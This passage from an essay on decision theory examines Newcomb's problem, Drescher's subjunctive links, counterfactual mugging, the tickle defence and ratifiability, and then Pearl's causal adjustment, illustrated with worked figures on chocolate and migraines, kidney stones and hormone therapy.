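An older example avoids that complaint. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagines a universe whose two halves match, so that he has a double who does whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he only has to throw a stone in his own. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing". He denies that it is true causation but holds that it is just as good for making sure that things get done. The bird's death is not defined in terms of Leslie's throw, but the example does require certainty that the double will do whatever Leslie does.

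### Why the predictor's correlation survives

Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem is similar to the raised-hand example. A few minutes before the choice, the predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the local state of the universe. It then uses the snapshot to run a simulation faster than real time, and puts the million in the opaque box only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. Drescher concedes that this is physically a little implausible and requires more than determinism. He also points out that the box has to be opaque, because if the agent could see the result of the simulation before choosing, the simulation would have to include its own result and might never finish.

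Drescher argues that if the agent takes only the opaque box, the snapshot must have recorded a state that leads to that choice. A simulation started from that state has the same result, so the predictor put the million in the box. By the same reasoning, if she takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty. The snapshot state has a property that corresponds to her choice, just as P corresponds to the raised hand, and the predictor made the million depend on that property.

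The snapshot state is a common cause of the prediction and the choice, so Drescher can't be discounting every correlation that has a common cause. In the street example, knowing about the car explains away the correlation, but here the agent knows nothing that would. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time and errs only through equipment faults unrelated to her. Then P(full | one box) is 0.99 and P(full | both boxes) is 0.01, and both stay the same however much she learns about her own character or brain. If she learned enough to settle what she will do, she would no longer be choosing. By contrast, a migraine sufferer can learn that she is in the pre-migraine state and still have to decide whether to eat the chocolate. Whether this difference justifies treating the two cases differently is a further dispute.

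People who take both boxes often say that the predictor has rigged the situation to reward irrationality. Drescher compares them to a student complaining about an examiner who gives points only for wrong answers. He thinks their complaint fails because the agent, unlike the student, knows about the rigging beforehand and can take it into account. A causal decision theorist can answer, as Stalnaker did, that the box is probably empty, and that this is bad news but no reason to choose differently. Drescher's reply therefore works only for someone who already accepts that an agent can have a choice about what she can't cause.

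### When both boxes are transparent

In a stranger version, both boxes are transparent. The predictor simulates what the agent would do if she saw a million dollars in the large box. If the simulated agent takes only that box, the predictor puts the million there. Otherwise, the predictor leaves the large box empty. The agent walks in and sees the million. Drescher claims that she should still leave the thousand dollars in the small box.

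Drescher argues that if she were to take both boxes, the earlier state of the universe would have been different, the simulation would have had a different result, and the large box would be empty. He holds that this is true even though she can see the million and nothing can remove it. He admits that the prescription is too counterintuitive for him to establish in a short talk.

Unlike Drescher, an ordinary evidential decision theorist who can see the million takes both boxes, as a causal decision theorist does. The million's probability is 1 on either option, so taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. Seeing the million has screened off the correlation, just as seeing the car did. Drescher therefore modifies evidentialism both by ignoring some correlations that an agent's raw conditional probabilities contain and by acting on some links that they no longer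 contain.

In support, he observes that people who agree with him do better. With a 99% accurate predictor, we can calculate how much better by comparing two agents before either looks into the boxes. The first would leave the thousand if she saw the million, but would take both boxes if she saw that the other box was empty. The second would take both in either case.

- First agent: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
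- Second agent: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The figures are a good reason to want to be the first kind of agent. They are a weaker reason to leave the thousand once you see the million, because they compare two kinds of people who mostly see different box contents. Among people who see the million, those who take both boxes get a thousand dollars more than those who leave the thousand. If the predictor never errs, nobody sees the million and takes both boxes, which is why the case looks better for Drescher when he assumes a perfect predictor.

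One could try to justify Drescher's choice causally. For all the agent knows, she is the simulated version of herself, and what the simulated agent does causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Drescher considers this defense in a footnote and limits it. The real agent may assume that she is real. Since her assumption is true, and nothing false follows from a truth, if "I am the real one" implied that taking both boxes pays more, then taking both boxes would pay more. Drescher's argument therefore has to work for an agent who assumes that she is real, and uncertainty about whether she is real can't replace the subjunctive link.

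A reader on the forum LessWrong raised a different problem. If the boxes are transparent, it may be unclear what the predictor has to predict. Imagine an agent who takes one box if the large one is full and both if it is empty. Either prediction about her will come true, so her dispositions don't determine which one the predictor makes. Drescher replied that in his version the predictor predicts only what she would do if she saw the million. This agent would take one box, so the predictor fills the large box. If it left the box empty, it would have made a mistake, even though she would then take both boxes and be right to do so.

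### Two simulations and a coin

The book also contains a version with two simulations, which Drescher later summarized on the same forum. The agent finds the large box empty and can deduce how a random event turned out. If it had turned out the other way, she would have received the million, provided she is someone who gives up the thousand in her present situation. Drescher argues that she should give it up and go home with nothing.

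He thought that Vladimir Nesov, another participant, had found a neater way to make the point. Nesov's case, called counterfactual mugging, has one simulation and a coin, and someone simply tells the agent how the coin landed. With the sums from Newcomb's problem, it could go like this. If the coin lands heads, a reliable predictor pays $1,000,000 to an agent who would give up $1,000 on tails. It lands tails. Before the toss, the two plans were worth:

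- Give up the thousand on tails: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
- Keep it on tails: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500

After the toss, giving it up is worth nothing and keeping it is worth $1,000. Drescher and Nesov both use the probabilities from before the toss, even though the agent already knows the result. Drescher added that he favors doing this in general, including in everyday decisions.

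That remark shows how he can treat the car and the visible million differently. The walker's case is simplest if her eyesight is perfect. Crossing a clear road is worth 1, stepping in front of a car is worth −50 and waiting is worth 0. Before she looks, the plan of crossing only if the road is clear is worth 0.5, and the plan of crossing regardless is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−50) = −24.5. The second plan does much worse when there is a car and no better when there isn't, because the traffic doesn't depend on her plan. With the transparent boxes, what she sees does depend on her plan, since the predictor filled the large box according to what she would do on seeing it full. So, by the same method, she should wait for the car and leave the thousand.

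The drawback is that she sometimes pays for a benefit she knows she will never get. Drescher noted that this is easier to accept if the coin is a quantum device and the many-worlds interpretation is correct. On that interpretation, which the book defends, both results happen, on different branches of reality, and the original probabilities describe something physical. An agent who loses on one branch then pays for a real gain on another. If the coin is an ordinary one, or the interpretation is wrong, that other branch may not exist, and she still has to be willing to pay.

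### What makes the link more than a correlation?

Peter McCluskey (2009), in another review titled *Good and Real*, agrees with Drescher that we should take one box but finds his reason unconvincing. Drescher places the subjunctive relation between causation and correlation, but McCluskey can't see why it should count as more than a correlation unless it is causation.

The LessWrong essay *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, which is sympathetic to Drescher, defines a subjunctive link as a relationship between a choice and the satisfaction of a goal in which the choice doesn't cause the goal's achievement or failure. Taken literally, this definition would include the relationship between giving up chocolate and escaping a migraine in Price's story, because it only rules out causal links. To exclude the chocolate case, we also need the explaining-away principle and a test for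 when something else accounts for a correlation.

McCluskey's own solution is that taking one box causes the money to be there. He thinks Drescher resists this because Drescher's concept of choice isn't clear enough. On McCluskey's view, someone can make a choice at a different time from when she notices that it has become irrevocable. If the agent in effect chose before the snapshot, her choice can cause the prediction without influencing the past. But this treats the earlier state of her brain, which a causal decision theorist would call the common cause, as the choice itself. Someone still undecided in front of the boxes may reasonably doubt that she has already chosen.

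*Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* also defends one-boxing, without assuming that the agent chooses early or affects the past. Only one of the agent's options will actually happen, and we construct the others in thought. These alternatives therefore don't need to share the actual world's past, and in a deterministic world a consistent alternative must have a different past. This explains how Drescher can say "the box would have been empty" without saying that anyone emptied it. But it doesn't tell us which constructions to use in choosing, so a causal decision theorist, who constructs the alternatives with the past held fixed, would still need a reason to construct them differently.

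The talk offers only part of such a reason. Drescher says that a convincing case would require a theory of the "would be-if" relation, which he doesn't have. Instead, he presents the answers he thinks the theory would have to give in a few important cases to spare agents from regretting their own rationality. This is a reasonable way to start looking for a theory, but the resulting theory couldn't settle doubts about the answer in Newcomb's problem, because Drescher required the theory to give that answer.

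The gap matters most when the correlation comes from other people rather than from a perfect simulation. Drescher applies the subjunctive link to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. In his version, each player gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other gets nothing. He assumes that both players will find the correct solution and know this about each other. Each can then reason that if she were to cooperate, the other would too, so both cooperate.

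Real players are less alike. If r is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, the evidential values are:

- V(cooperate) = 99r
- V(defect) = r + 100(1 − r) = 100 − 99r

Cooperating is better whenever r is above about 0.505, which seems to require only a very modest similarity between the players. But suppose r is 0.8 partly because the two players went to the same school, where some classes picked up a habit of cooperating and others a habit of defecting. That habit looks like another common cause, so the explaining-away principle should remove the part of the correlation that the habit accounts for and keep the part that comes from both players reasoning through the same problem. Drescher hoped that a weakened "would be-if" relation would justify cooperation between imperfect reasoners, but he said he knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment of the question. Without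 one, the players can't tell how much of the 0.8 to use.

Wei Dai, who had proposed a rival approach called updateless decision theory, had the same trouble as McCluskey in understanding the subjunctive relation. He was also worried that neither evidential nor causal decision theorists seemed to feel any need to answer Drescher's ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was working on a similar theory, replied that he read the account as partial progress toward a solution, not something well defined, and suspected that Drescher might agree.

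Dai later reported hearing from Drescher that he now considered both the book's approach to decision theory and a newer approach of his own inadequate, and was starting again from a fresh perspective. By Dai's account, Drescher found updateless decision theory more promising, though he wasn't sure that it was right either. In that theory, an agent picks the best plan for responding to whatever she might observe, using the probabilities she had before observing anything. Drescher had already recommended something close to this for the coin. An agent who chooses this way doesn't first have to work out which of her correlations are explained away.

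## Can knowing your own motives remove a misleading correlation?

Drescher kept the evidential rule but added a principle that excludes some correlations from it. Other defenders of evidential decision theory think the rule needs no such addition, at least in the medical cases. They argue that someone who knows why she wants the chocolate learns nothing more about her condition by eating it, so the misleading correlation is gone from her own probabilities by the time she applies the rule.

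This argument is called the tickle defence, after a fanciful version in which the common cause gives the agent a tickle that she notices before acting. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines a tickle in the left little finger whenever the predictor has put the million in the box. Someone who feels it knows the money is there, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

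### A craving for chocolate

The defence has two premises:

- The common cause influences the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires.
- The agent knows what those beliefs and desires are, and she believes that the cause works only through them.

Given what she knows, the act is therefore no further evidence about the cause, and the bad outcome is equally probable whichever option she chooses. Evidential and causal decision theory both recommend the option that is better in itself.

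To apply this to the migraine example, suppose that the pre-migraine state M makes people eat chocolate only by making them crave it. People in M have the craving with probability 0.875, and other people have it with probability 0.25. Anyone with the craving eats with probability 0.9, and anyone without it eats with probability 0.1. These figures reproduce the original ones, since 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8 and 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. For 2,000 people:

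| | Eat | Abstain | Share of eaters in M | Share of abstainers in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, in M | 315 | 35 | | |
| Craving, not in M | 360 | 40 | | |
| All with the craving | 675 | 75 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| No craving, in M | 5 | 45 | | |
| No craving, not in M | 120 | 1,080 | | |
| All without the craving | 125 | 1,125 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Taken together, 320 of the 800 eaters are in M, which is the familiar 0.40. But among people with the craving, eaters and abstainers are equally likely to be in M, and the same is true among people without it. With chocolate worth +1 and a migraine worth −10, the evidential values are:

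- With the craving: V(eat) = 1 − 4.67 = −3.67 and V(abstain) = −4.67
- Without the craving: V(eat) = 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 and V(abstain) = −0.40

Eating is better by exactly 1 in both cases, as it is for a causal decision theorist. The craving is bad news, because it raises the probability of M from 0.2 to 0.47. But she gets that news when she feels the craving, and not eating the chocolate won't lower the probability again.

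She only has to notice that she wants chocolate, not find out whether she is in M, which would take a medical test if it were possible at all.

### Beliefs, desires and final decisions

Not every common cause produces a craving, so the philosopher Ellery Eells developed a more general version of the defence, most fully in a 1982 book. He replaced the tickle with what became known as a *metatickle*, a fact about the agent's own beliefs and desires. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, Eells assumes that a common cause makes a rational person act by giving her beliefs and desires that favour the act over the alternatives, and that she believes the cause works this way. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) puts the idea more simply, saying that a rational agent knows that her choices depend only on her beliefs, her desires and her deliberation.

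Eells's version doesn't require any particular sensation. However M works, it can affect her choice only through the probabilities and utilities she puts into the formula, and she knows those. The argument also covers Newcomb's problem if the predictor relies on something that influences her choice in this way. But it applies only to agents who are rational and know their own probabilities and utilities.

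These can change while she deliberates. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) describes how Eells's agent handles this. She calculates the values of her options, inclines towards one of them tentatively, and then recalculates with that inclination as part of her evidence. Suppose the migraine sufferer starts with only the statistics, so that eating is worth −3 and abstaining −0.67. She inclines towards abstaining. If she learns from this inclination everything about M that she would have learned from abstaining, the probability of M is now 0.067 whether she eats or abstains. Eating is then worth 0.33 and abstaining −0.67, so she changes her mind.

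*Egan and Agents* objects that she may never stop changing her mind. Her new inclination to eat suggests that she is in M after all, which seems to make abstaining attractive again. But the new inclination can raise the probability of M to 0.40 for both options. Eating is then worth −3 and abstaining −4, so she has no reason to reconsider. She wavers only if she goes back to using a different probability of M for each option.

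Richard Jeffrey proposed a related test in 1983, in a revised edition of his 1965 book. The test separates making a final decision from carrying it out. An option is *ratifiable* if, supposing that the agent has finally decided on it, carrying it out has at least as high an evidential value as doing anything else:

V(do A | decided on A) ≥ V(do B | decided on A), for every alternative B

In the migraine example, suppose she has decided to abstain and that this puts the probability of M at 0.067. If actually eating would give her no further evidence about M, eating is still better by 1, so abstaining isn't ratifiable. Eating is ratifiable, because it is also better by 1 if she has decided to eat. In Newcomb's problem, suppose that a final decision to take one box makes it 99% probable that the million is there. Taking one box is then worth $990,000, but switching to both at the last moment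 is worth $991,000. If a final decision to take both makes the probability 1%, taking both is worth $11,000 and switching to one is worth $10,000, so only taking both boxes is ratifiable.

Jeffrey's test requires less of the agent than Eells's version of the defence, because she doesn't have to know what motivates her or even which option she favours. She supposes each decision in turn, and the supposed decision takes the place of the craving. But this works only if the common cause doesn't affect what happens after the decision.

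Suppose that, after deciding to abstain, people in M eat anyway 10% of the time and other people 1% of the time. If she has decided to abstain, eating would raise the probability of M from 0.067 to 0.42, while abstaining would lower it slightly to 0.06. Eating is worth −3.17 and abstaining −0.61, so abstaining passes the test. Jeffrey later wrote in the book chapter *Decision* that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases".

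### How well does she have to know herself?

With the values used here, eating is better than abstaining by

V(eat) − V(abstain) = 1 − 10 × [P(M | eat) − P(M | abstain)]

where both probabilities take into account everything she knows. The correlation doesn't have to vanish for her to eat, but abstaining wins again once the gap between the two probabilities exceeds 0.1.

David Lewis accepted in 1981 that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if being rational includes knowing oneself, but he replied that a decision theory should also guide less rational people. *Egan and Agents* agrees with him. It interprets the medical cases as involving an agent who gets no evidence of her condition until she acts, and holds that a decision theory has to cover those cases as described.

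The craving example shows how demanding the requirement is. Suppose the sufferer can't be sure whether she has a real craving or an ordinary liking for chocolate, and her impression is equally likely to be right in both cases. Whether she has a real craving still determines how likely she is to eat.

| Her impression is right | Gap if she seems to have the craving | Better option | Gap if she seems not to | Better option |
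|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.26 | abstain | 0.16 | abstain |
| 95% | 0.18 | abstain | 0.09 | eat |
| 98% | 0.098 | eat | 0.04 | eat |
| 99% | 0.055 | eat | 0.02 | eat |

She eats regardless of her impression only if her impressions are right about 98% of the time. Accuracy has to be this high because few people with a real craving abstain. At 90% accuracy, more than half of the people who think they have the craving but abstain don't have it, so abstaining suggests that her impression was wrong. If a migraine were worth −100, as in *Egan and Agents*, the gap would have to be below 0.01. A causal decision theorist eats in every row of the table.

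A defender of Eells can answer that the table describes someone whose unnoticed motives affect her actions directly. If she acts only on what she believes about her desires, that belief screens off the correlation even when it is mistaken, just as the careful walker's glance did at the curb. Imperfect self-knowledge is a problem only if motives she has misread still affect what she does. In ordinary people they surely do, but Eells was describing a rational agent, and he and Lewis disagreed partly about whether such motives could affect what a rational agent does.

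The common cause could also affect how people carry out their choices. Suppose she knows for certain that she has the craving, but M also slightly weakens people's resolve. Among people with the craving, 92% of those in M eat, compared with 88% of the others. The probability of M is then 0.48 if she eats and 0.37 if she abstains. This gap of 0.11 puts abstaining ahead by about 0.09, so a difference of four percentage points in how often people eat is enough to make the defence fail.

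Knowing her own motives too well also causes trouble. If her act depends only on her beliefs and desires, and she knows both, she can work out what she will do. Suppose she concludes that she will certainly eat. Abstaining then has probability zero, and P(M | abstain) is undefined, as it was for the walker who never crosses in front of a car. We could avoid this by leaving a tiny chance that she abstains by accident. If such accidents are random, abstaining is no evidence about M, and the defence works. If they happen mostly to people who aren't in M, abstaining is evidence that she isn't in M, and the defence fails. So the defence needs an assumption about what causes acts that a rational agent is nearly certain she won't perform.

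### Is it a decision at all?

Jeffrey came to think that people in such cases aren't really making a decision. *Decision* discusses the smoking gene, which the statistician R. A. Fisher seriously proposed in the 1950s. In Jeffrey's version, a smoker with the bad form of the gene continues smoking with probability 0.9 and gets cancer with probability 0.2. With the good form, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. The smoker assigns a probability of 0.3 to having the bad form.

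The probability of cancer is then 0.093 for someone who continues and 0.025 for someone who quits. With the utilities Jeffrey assigns, continuing is worse by 1.8. But if the smoker learned that the gene was bad, continuing would be better by 4.2, and if she learned that it was good, by 4.96. An evidential decision theorist who quits therefore knows that either result of a genetic test would make her regret it. Jeffrey agrees that quitting would be foolish. His explanation is that the gene has already fixed the smoker's odds of continuing, so she is finding out what she will do rather than deciding.

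Part of his argument is arithmetical. The conditional probabilities in such a problem fix the probability of the act itself. For the chocolate example,

P(eat) / P(abstain) = [P(eat | M) × P(M | abstain)] / [P(abstain | M) × P(M | eat)]

which is (0.8 × 0.067) / (0.2 × 0.40), or about 0.67. Someone who applies all these figures to herself has to give eating a probability of 0.40, the share of eaters in the original table. But when she makes up her mind, that probability goes to nearly 0 or nearly 1, so at least one of the other figures has to change.

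Jeffrey says that in an ordinary decision, the probabilities of outcomes given each act stay fixed while the probability of the act changes. In Fisher's case, the probabilities given the gene stay fixed instead. Jeffrey compares Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's drawing of an endless staircase, in which every step looks possible but the whole doesn't.

The arithmetic shows that the statistics can't all describe her throughout her deliberation. It is more natural to conclude that some of the population's figures don't apply to someone who is deliberating about them than that she has no decision to make. She has a box of chocolates in front of her and can eat one or not.

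### Abstaining because of the statistics

Price defended evidential decision theory along these lines. The abstainers in the original table didn't feel like eating chocolate, or had other everyday reasons. If the sufferer abstains because chocolate goes with migraines, she has a reason they didn't have. As *Egan and Agents* quotes him, her deliberation provides "an alternative causal explanation" of her abstaining that doesn't involve M. Price relies on a principle of total evidence, which says that a probability judgment should take into account all the available relevant evidence. Her reason for abstaining is part of that evidence, so she needs the probability of M given that she abstains to avoid bad news about M, rather than the plain P(M | abstain). Price thinks she can't know this probability, so she should ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate.

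*Egan and Agents* grants that abstaining is no longer good evidence but points out that eating may still be bad evidence, because if she eats, M probably explains why the chocolate appealed to her. Suppose she keeps P(M | eat) at 0.40 and the plain probability of M at 0.2. The plain probability is a weighted average of the probabilities given each option, so P(M | abstain) can't be above 0.2. Abstaining is then worth at least −2 and eating is worth −3, so an evidential decision theorist abstains even without knowing P(M | abstain) exactly.

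*Egan and Agents* proposes that in such a case she use the same made-up probability of M for both options, by default the average of her probabilities of M given each option. With the original figures, the average is 0.23 and eating comes out ahead by 1, as it would with any other shared value. This works, but she may only equalize the probability of something that her act doesn't influence. She therefore needs causal information to apply the rule, and the tickle defence was supposed to make that information unnecessary.

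A better answer for Price is that the plain probability of 0.2 is out of date. Knab (2018) suggests in *Three Problems in Formal Epistemology* that she ask what she would have done if she had never heard of the correlation. If she would have eaten, she belongs with the eaters in the original table, and her probability of M should already be 0.40. Abstaining now because of what she has read doesn't change that probability, so eating is worth −3 and abstaining −4. If she wouldn't have eaten, the probability is 0.067 whether she eats or abstains, and eating is again better by 1.

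Knab gives the example of a man who hears that academics tend to own Volvos and buys one in the hope of becoming an academic. Whatever leads academics to buy Volvos was already doing so before anyone noticed the correlation. The man bought his only because he had heard of it, so his purchase isn't evidence that he shares whatever academics have in common.

This also shows a weakness in Eells's version. Someone who forces himself to drink because he has heard that drinkers have high IQs has beliefs and desires that lead him to drink. As Knab points out, these aren't evidence of a high IQ, because he wouldn't have drunk if he hadn't heard about the correlation. So an agent has to know where her motives came from as well as what they are.

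The philosopher Arif Ahmed made the tickle defence part of a larger argument for evidential decision theory in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He argues that if a lesion did make people smoke, it would most plausibly do so by making them want to, much as addictive drugs act on the brain's reward system. A woman who knows how much she wants a cigarette would then get no further evidence of the lesion from smoking it, so evidential decision theory permits her to smoke. She doesn't have to be certain that the lesion works this way, and Ahmed calculates how confident she has to be. He concludes that realistic medical cases give no reason to prefer causal decision theory, because both theories recommend the same choice in them.

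Ahmed's conclusion depends on the medical case being realistic. If a lesion instead changed how people reason, for example by making them more likely to become evidential decision theorists, someone might know all her desires and still learn about the lesion from how she reaches her choice. Her choice would stop being evidence of the lesion only if she also knew how she reasons. Ahmed accepts that evidential and causal decision theory disagree in Newcomb's problem and in certain deterministic cases, and argues that the evidential answer is better. He doesn't use the tickle defence to argue that evidential decision theorists should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

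### Should evidential reasoners take both boxes?

Knab goes further and argues that evidential decision theorists should take both boxes. He imagines a cash machine in the desert with $1,000 sticking out of its slot. Before your turn, half of your thousand friends take the money and half leave it. Those who leave it then find an email from their bank, sent moments before they refused, about a $1,000,000 deposit. The machine evidently predicts what people will do.

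The friends who refused didn't know about the deposits. An evidential decision theorist who didn't know about them would have taken the $1,000, so she lacks the feature that made her friends refuse. If she refuses now in order to get the million, her refusal is not evidence that she has that feature, as in the example of buying the Volvo.

Knab then adds a second group of friends who have seen all this. None of them would have refused without knowing about the correlation, but some now refuse, and those who do also get the million. He replies that these refusers must have a different feature, which makes people refuse once they hear about the correlation. An evidential decision theorist doesn't have this feature either, because she has just concluded that she shouldn't refuse. The same reasoning applies to a third group and any later ones.

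This argument is convincing if the machine detects something like a gene. But it assumes that anyone who refuses now must share a feature that already made an earlier group refuse. A machine that simulates each person's deliberation doesn't need such a feature, because it can predict a refusal that comes from a new line of thought. The refusers may have nothing in common except that they were going to refuse. The evidential decision theorist's refusal would then be excellent evidence of the million, even if she would have taken the $1,000 in every earlier group.

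Knab considers a predictor that is equally accurate whether or not people believe in it. He infers that whatever makes people refuse the money would also have made them refuse it without the belief. This doesn't follow, because a predictor that simulates people could correctly predict both that someone who believes in it will refuse the money and that the same person would take it without the belief.

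The philosopher Brian Skyrms found another difficulty for Eells's defence in Newcomb's problem by modeling deliberation as a process in time. In his model, as Huttegger presents it, the agent's probability of choosing an option rises while that option has the higher evidential value. As she becomes more certain of what she will do, she knows more about her motives, so the correlation weakens. It disappears when she is completely certain.

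In the chocolate case, let p be her current probability of eating, and suppose that the gap in P(M) between the options is 0.33 × 4p(1 − p). The gap is largest, at 0.33, when p is 0.5, and it is zero when p is 0 or 1. If she starts at 0.5, abstaining looks better, so p falls until it reaches about 0.08, where the gap is 0.1 and the two options have the same value. If p fell any further, eating would look better and p would rise again. So she stays at about 0.08, nearly sure that she will abstain but unable to become certain. She ends up certain that she will eat only if she starts above about 0.92. Skyrms describes a similar agent in Newcomb's problem, who is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts" and gets stuck close to taking one box.

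Eells replied by adding the urgency of the decision to the model, so that the agent avoids staying undecided as time runs out. Huttegger objects that this makes the model a new decision theory, because it adds an attitude to deliberation that isn't part of the agent's preferences.

His own solution is to let the correlation weaken throughout deliberation, whether or not she is getting closer to certainty. When two options tie but her choice would still tell her something about the state of the world, she can learn more by examining her motives, so she should keep thinking. In the chocolate example, p might still fall to 0.08 at first. But as she keeps thinking, the gap falls below 0.1, eating becomes the better option, and p rises to 1. Huttegger shows that in Newcomb's problem every such process ends with the agent certain that she will take both boxes, as long as the correlation keeps shrinking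 towards zero.

That condition is an assumption of the model. Huttegger says that the two theories still disagree when an agent expects that her deliberation won't completely control what she does. The four-point difference in resolve was a small example of this.

Whether the assumption is reasonable in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor predicts. If it predicts her final decision, then once she has decided, a last-second change of mind would be no evidence about whether the million is in the box, and she may as well take the extra $1,000. If it simulates everything up to the movement of her hand, it predicts the change of mind too, so reaching for the second box would still be strong evidence that the million isn't there, however well she knew her own motives.

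## Can interventions and data show which correlations to discount?

The tickle defence requires the migraine sufferer to know her own motives very well. She needs less self-knowledge if she knows what causes what, because she can then calculate how likely a migraine would be if something unrelated to her condition determined whether she ate the chocolate. Judea Pearl developed the standard notation for this calculation, which expresses the explaining-away principle mathematically. The calculation works on any causal network whose arrows we already know, and often on ordinary statistics too. But she still has to decide whether statistics about other people apply to someone who is making a choice.

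### Cutting the arrows into the act

Pearl writes do(eat) for an *intervention* that makes someone eat. To find its effects, we delete every arrow that points into eating, set eating to "yes" and leave the rest of the network alone. Before the deletion, the probability that someone is in the pre-migraine state M, eats chocolate and gets a migraine is

P(M) × P(eat | M) × P(migraine | M)

The middle factor describes how M affects eating. The intervention overrides that influence, so we drop the factor and add up the rest over the two possibilities for M:

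P(migraine | do(eat)) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

An intervention that stops her eating removes the same factor, so P(migraine | do(not eat)) is also 0.2. The ordinary conditional probabilities were 0.40 given eating and 0.067 given not eating. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (Stern, 2016) sets out Pearl's rule for choosing, which weights each outcome by its probability given do(act). Under this rule, eating is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and abstaining is worth −2, the same values as in causal decision theory.

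The answer depends on the graph. If chocolate triggers migraines by bringing on M, the arrow runs from eating to M. No arrow points into eating, so intervening on it deletes nothing. The probabilities given do(eat) and do(not eat) are then 0.40 and 0.067, and she should abstain. Both graphs fit the original table of 100 people equally well. Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this limitation is "No causes in, no causes out", quoted in Eagle's *Causal Fictionalism* (2023).

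### Adjusting for the craving

Usually nobody has intervened, and we have only a record of what people did. We can still recover the effect of an intervention if the record includes the right variables.

A *back-door path* is a route through the graph from the act to the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the act. In the version of the story with a craving, the only such path is

eating ← craving ← M → migraine

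It carries the misleading correlation. Pearl's *back-door formula* applies to any set of variables Z that blocks every back-door path and contains no effect of the act:

P(outcome | do(act)) = sum over z of P(outcome | act and z) × P(z)

We sort people into groups that are alike in Z, find how often the outcome occurs among those who act in each group, and average these rates, weighting each by its group's share of the whole population.

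The craving blocks the path, so we can use it even though nobody has measured M. Of the 2,000 people in the earlier table, 750 had the craving, a share of 0.375. Migraines followed in 46.7% of the people with the craving who ate and in 4% of the people without it who ate. So

P(migraine | do(eat)) = 0.467 × 0.375 + 0.04 × 0.625 = 0.2

Among people who abstained, the rates within the two groups were also 46.7% and 4%, so the adjusted figure for abstaining is 0.2 as well.

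We can see where the misleading 0.40 came from by calculating it in the same way. The rates within the groups stay the same, but the weights change, because 84% of the people who ate had the craving:

P(migraine | eat) = 0.467 × 0.84 + 0.04 × 0.16 = 0.40

The discounting comes entirely from the change in weights. Causal decision theory makes the same change when it replaces P(S | A) with P(S). Its hypotheses S, about how things stand independently of the choice, play the same role as Z. Papineau recommends this weighted average to agents who don't know the details of their situation, since it measures how likely the act is to make the difference.

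The formula works only if some people in every group chose each option. If everyone with the craving ate, we would have no data on people who had the craving and abstained. The choice of variables in Z also matters, because adjusting for a common effect can create a correlation, and adjusting for a step between act and outcome can hide a real effect.

### Kidney stones

With chocolate, adjustment removes the correlation. It can also reverse one. In 1986, Charig and colleagues published a comparison of treatments for kidney stones in the *British Medical Journal*. Open surgery had succeeded less often than a keyhole method overall, yet it had done better for small stones and for large ones:

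| | Open surgery | Keyhole method |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Large stones are harder to treat, and three quarters of the open operations were for large stones, compared with less than a quarter of the keyhole ones. Stone size therefore affected both the treatment and its success. Small stones made up 51% of the 700 cases, so the back-door formula gives:

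- Open surgery: 0.51 × 0.93 + 0.49 × 0.73 = about 83%
- Keyhole method: 0.51 × 0.87 + 0.49 × 0.69 = about 78%

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It shows that discounting a correlation can mean reversing it, not just giving it less weight. Someone who reduced the keyhole method's five-point lead to zero would have no reason to prefer either treatment for its success rate, but the adjusted figures give her a reason to choose open surgery. The explaining-away principle, which covers acts that do nothing to bring about the outcome, is therefore a special case of the more general rule of using the difference that remains after accounting for the common causes, whatever its size or direction.

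A patient who knows the size of her stone can use the figures for that size and doesn't need the average. The adjusted figures don't prove that open surgery was better, because the open operations dated from 1972 to 1980 and the keyhole ones from 1980 to 1985, and adjusting for stone size doesn't account for other changes between those periods.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Relying on adjusted figures can be a serious mistake. For years, many doctors prescribed hormone therapy after menopause partly to protect the heart. In the Nurses' Health Study, which had followed a large group of American nurses since 1976, current hormone users had a 39% lower risk of major coronary disease than women who had never used hormones, even after adjustment for age, smoking and other risk factors (Grodstein et al., 2000).

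The Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial, assigned about 16,600 women to take either combined estrogen and progestin or a placebo. In 2002 its investigators reported that coronary disease was 29% more common in the hormone group, or about 7 extra cases a year for every 10,000 women. They had stopped the trial early because the overall risks exceeded the benefits.

A common cause seemed to explain part of the conflict. Women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and better off than those who didn't, and the adjustments might have missed some of this difference. Later analyses suggested that there was more to the explanation. Hernán and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the nurses' data as if they came from a trial, following women from the time they started hormones and comparing them with similar women who didn't start. In the first two years, the women who started had a 42% higher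 rate of coronary disease. Over the whole follow-up, their rate was 4% lower. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. An analysis of current users partly misses early harm, because a woman who has a heart attack soon after starting may have stopped taking hormones by the time researchers next count the users.

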